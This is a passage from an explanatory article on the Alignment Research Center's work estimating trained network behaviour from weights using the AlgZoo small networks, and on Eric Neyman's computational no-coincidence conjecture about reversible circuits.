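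Depth is therefore an obstacle even when the weights are random. Trained weights are a further problem, because training can create the kind of dependence between units that these approximations leave out.

### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, published as test cases for this kind of estimate. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The Center has spent the most time on recurrent networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

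| Length of list | Hidden units | Parameters | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Much more efficient |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate yet |

For two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network gives each position a score, and the difference between the scores is linear within each of six wedges of the plane. In four wedges, the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the difference is almost proportional to x₀ − x₁, but its two coefficients differ in size by about one part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only in a sliver next to the line x₀ = x₁. The size of the sliver gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a few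 operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

Checking every linear region takes too long for networks that run for more steps. For the 32-parameter network, the Center reduced the work by using approximate symmetries between regions. The analysis also led to a hand-built network that performs the same task with 99.99% accuracy.

In the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what some of the neurons do. One holds m, the largest number seen up to the previous step. Another computes ReLU(x − m), the amount by which the newest number x exceeds m. Adding the two gives the new maximum. Other neurons track the maximum of the list with one number left out. These are useful because leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

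Using this idea, the researchers built a 99% accurate network by hand with 22 hidden units. But they explained only five of the trained network's 16 hidden units, and those only approximately. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and the researchers have no adequate way to account for the combined effect of the approximations.

Sampling is hard to beat here because running the network takes so little computation. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take 29 million and typically measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues covered networks with thousands of weights, but they were compared with exhaustive testing, which is much slower than sampling when an estimate is enough. The Center would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection.

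### Whether every surprising fact has an explanation

Researchers may have failed to explain a 432-parameter network only because they have not found the right method. Or some networks may behave in surprising ways for no reason that anyone could state briefly. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, turns this second possibility into a mathematical question about circuits. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

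The circuits are reversible, meaning different inputs always give different outputs. Each takes and returns 3n bits. A circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

A circuit that behaved like a random permutation of its possible inputs would almost never satisfy P. Each of the 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros would have a 2^−n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about e^(−2^n), which is about 10^−445 for n = 10. But some circuits satisfy P for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit satisfies it because the final zeros become ones.

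The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every circuit C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π makes V accept.

A random circuit here has n² layers, each with n gates. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires among its gates, three per gate, and each gate computes a function chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. Neyman expects other distributions to work as well if the circuits are deep enough.

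Neyman chose reversible circuits because deep random circuits of ordinary gates often compute a constant function, so always returning 1 would be no coincidence. A verifier could also test whether a circuit always returns 1 by trying a few random inputs, whereas exceptions to P can be so rare that random inputs would not reveal them.

The verifier may accept some circuits that do not have the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n seemingly at random. The expected number of exceptions, counting only the scrambled bits, is about one, so the circuit has a chance of about 1/e, or 37%, of having property P. Because V must accept every circuit that has P, the advice may only need to point out the unchanged bits, which makes P plausible but does not prove it.

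If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, because deciding whether a circuit has P is coNP-complete. The conjecture is much weaker because it allows V to make mistakes on a small share of random circuits. An Alignment Forum post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, points out that refuting it would still prove that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ, which nobody has done. The post also shows that, under an extra assumption, the share of circuits without the property that V wrongly accepts can be made arbitrarily small. Its author is inclined to think the conjecture is false.

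If the conjecture is true, every circuit with this surprising property has a short piece of advice that passes an algorithm's check, while almost no random circuit has such advice. The Center hopes the advice would describe the circuit's structure, but the conjecture does not require this. The conjecture also does not provide a way to find the advice, and it concerns one property of Boolean circuits rather than the accuracy of trained networks. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because ruling out pure chance may be impossible.

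If the conjecture is false, every efficient verifier either misses some circuits with the property or can be made to accept more than 1% of random ones. Neyman writes that this might cause the Center to lose faith that neural networks are explainable and to change its research direction. Particular networks, like the 10-parameter one, could still have good explanations, and sampling would work as well as before.
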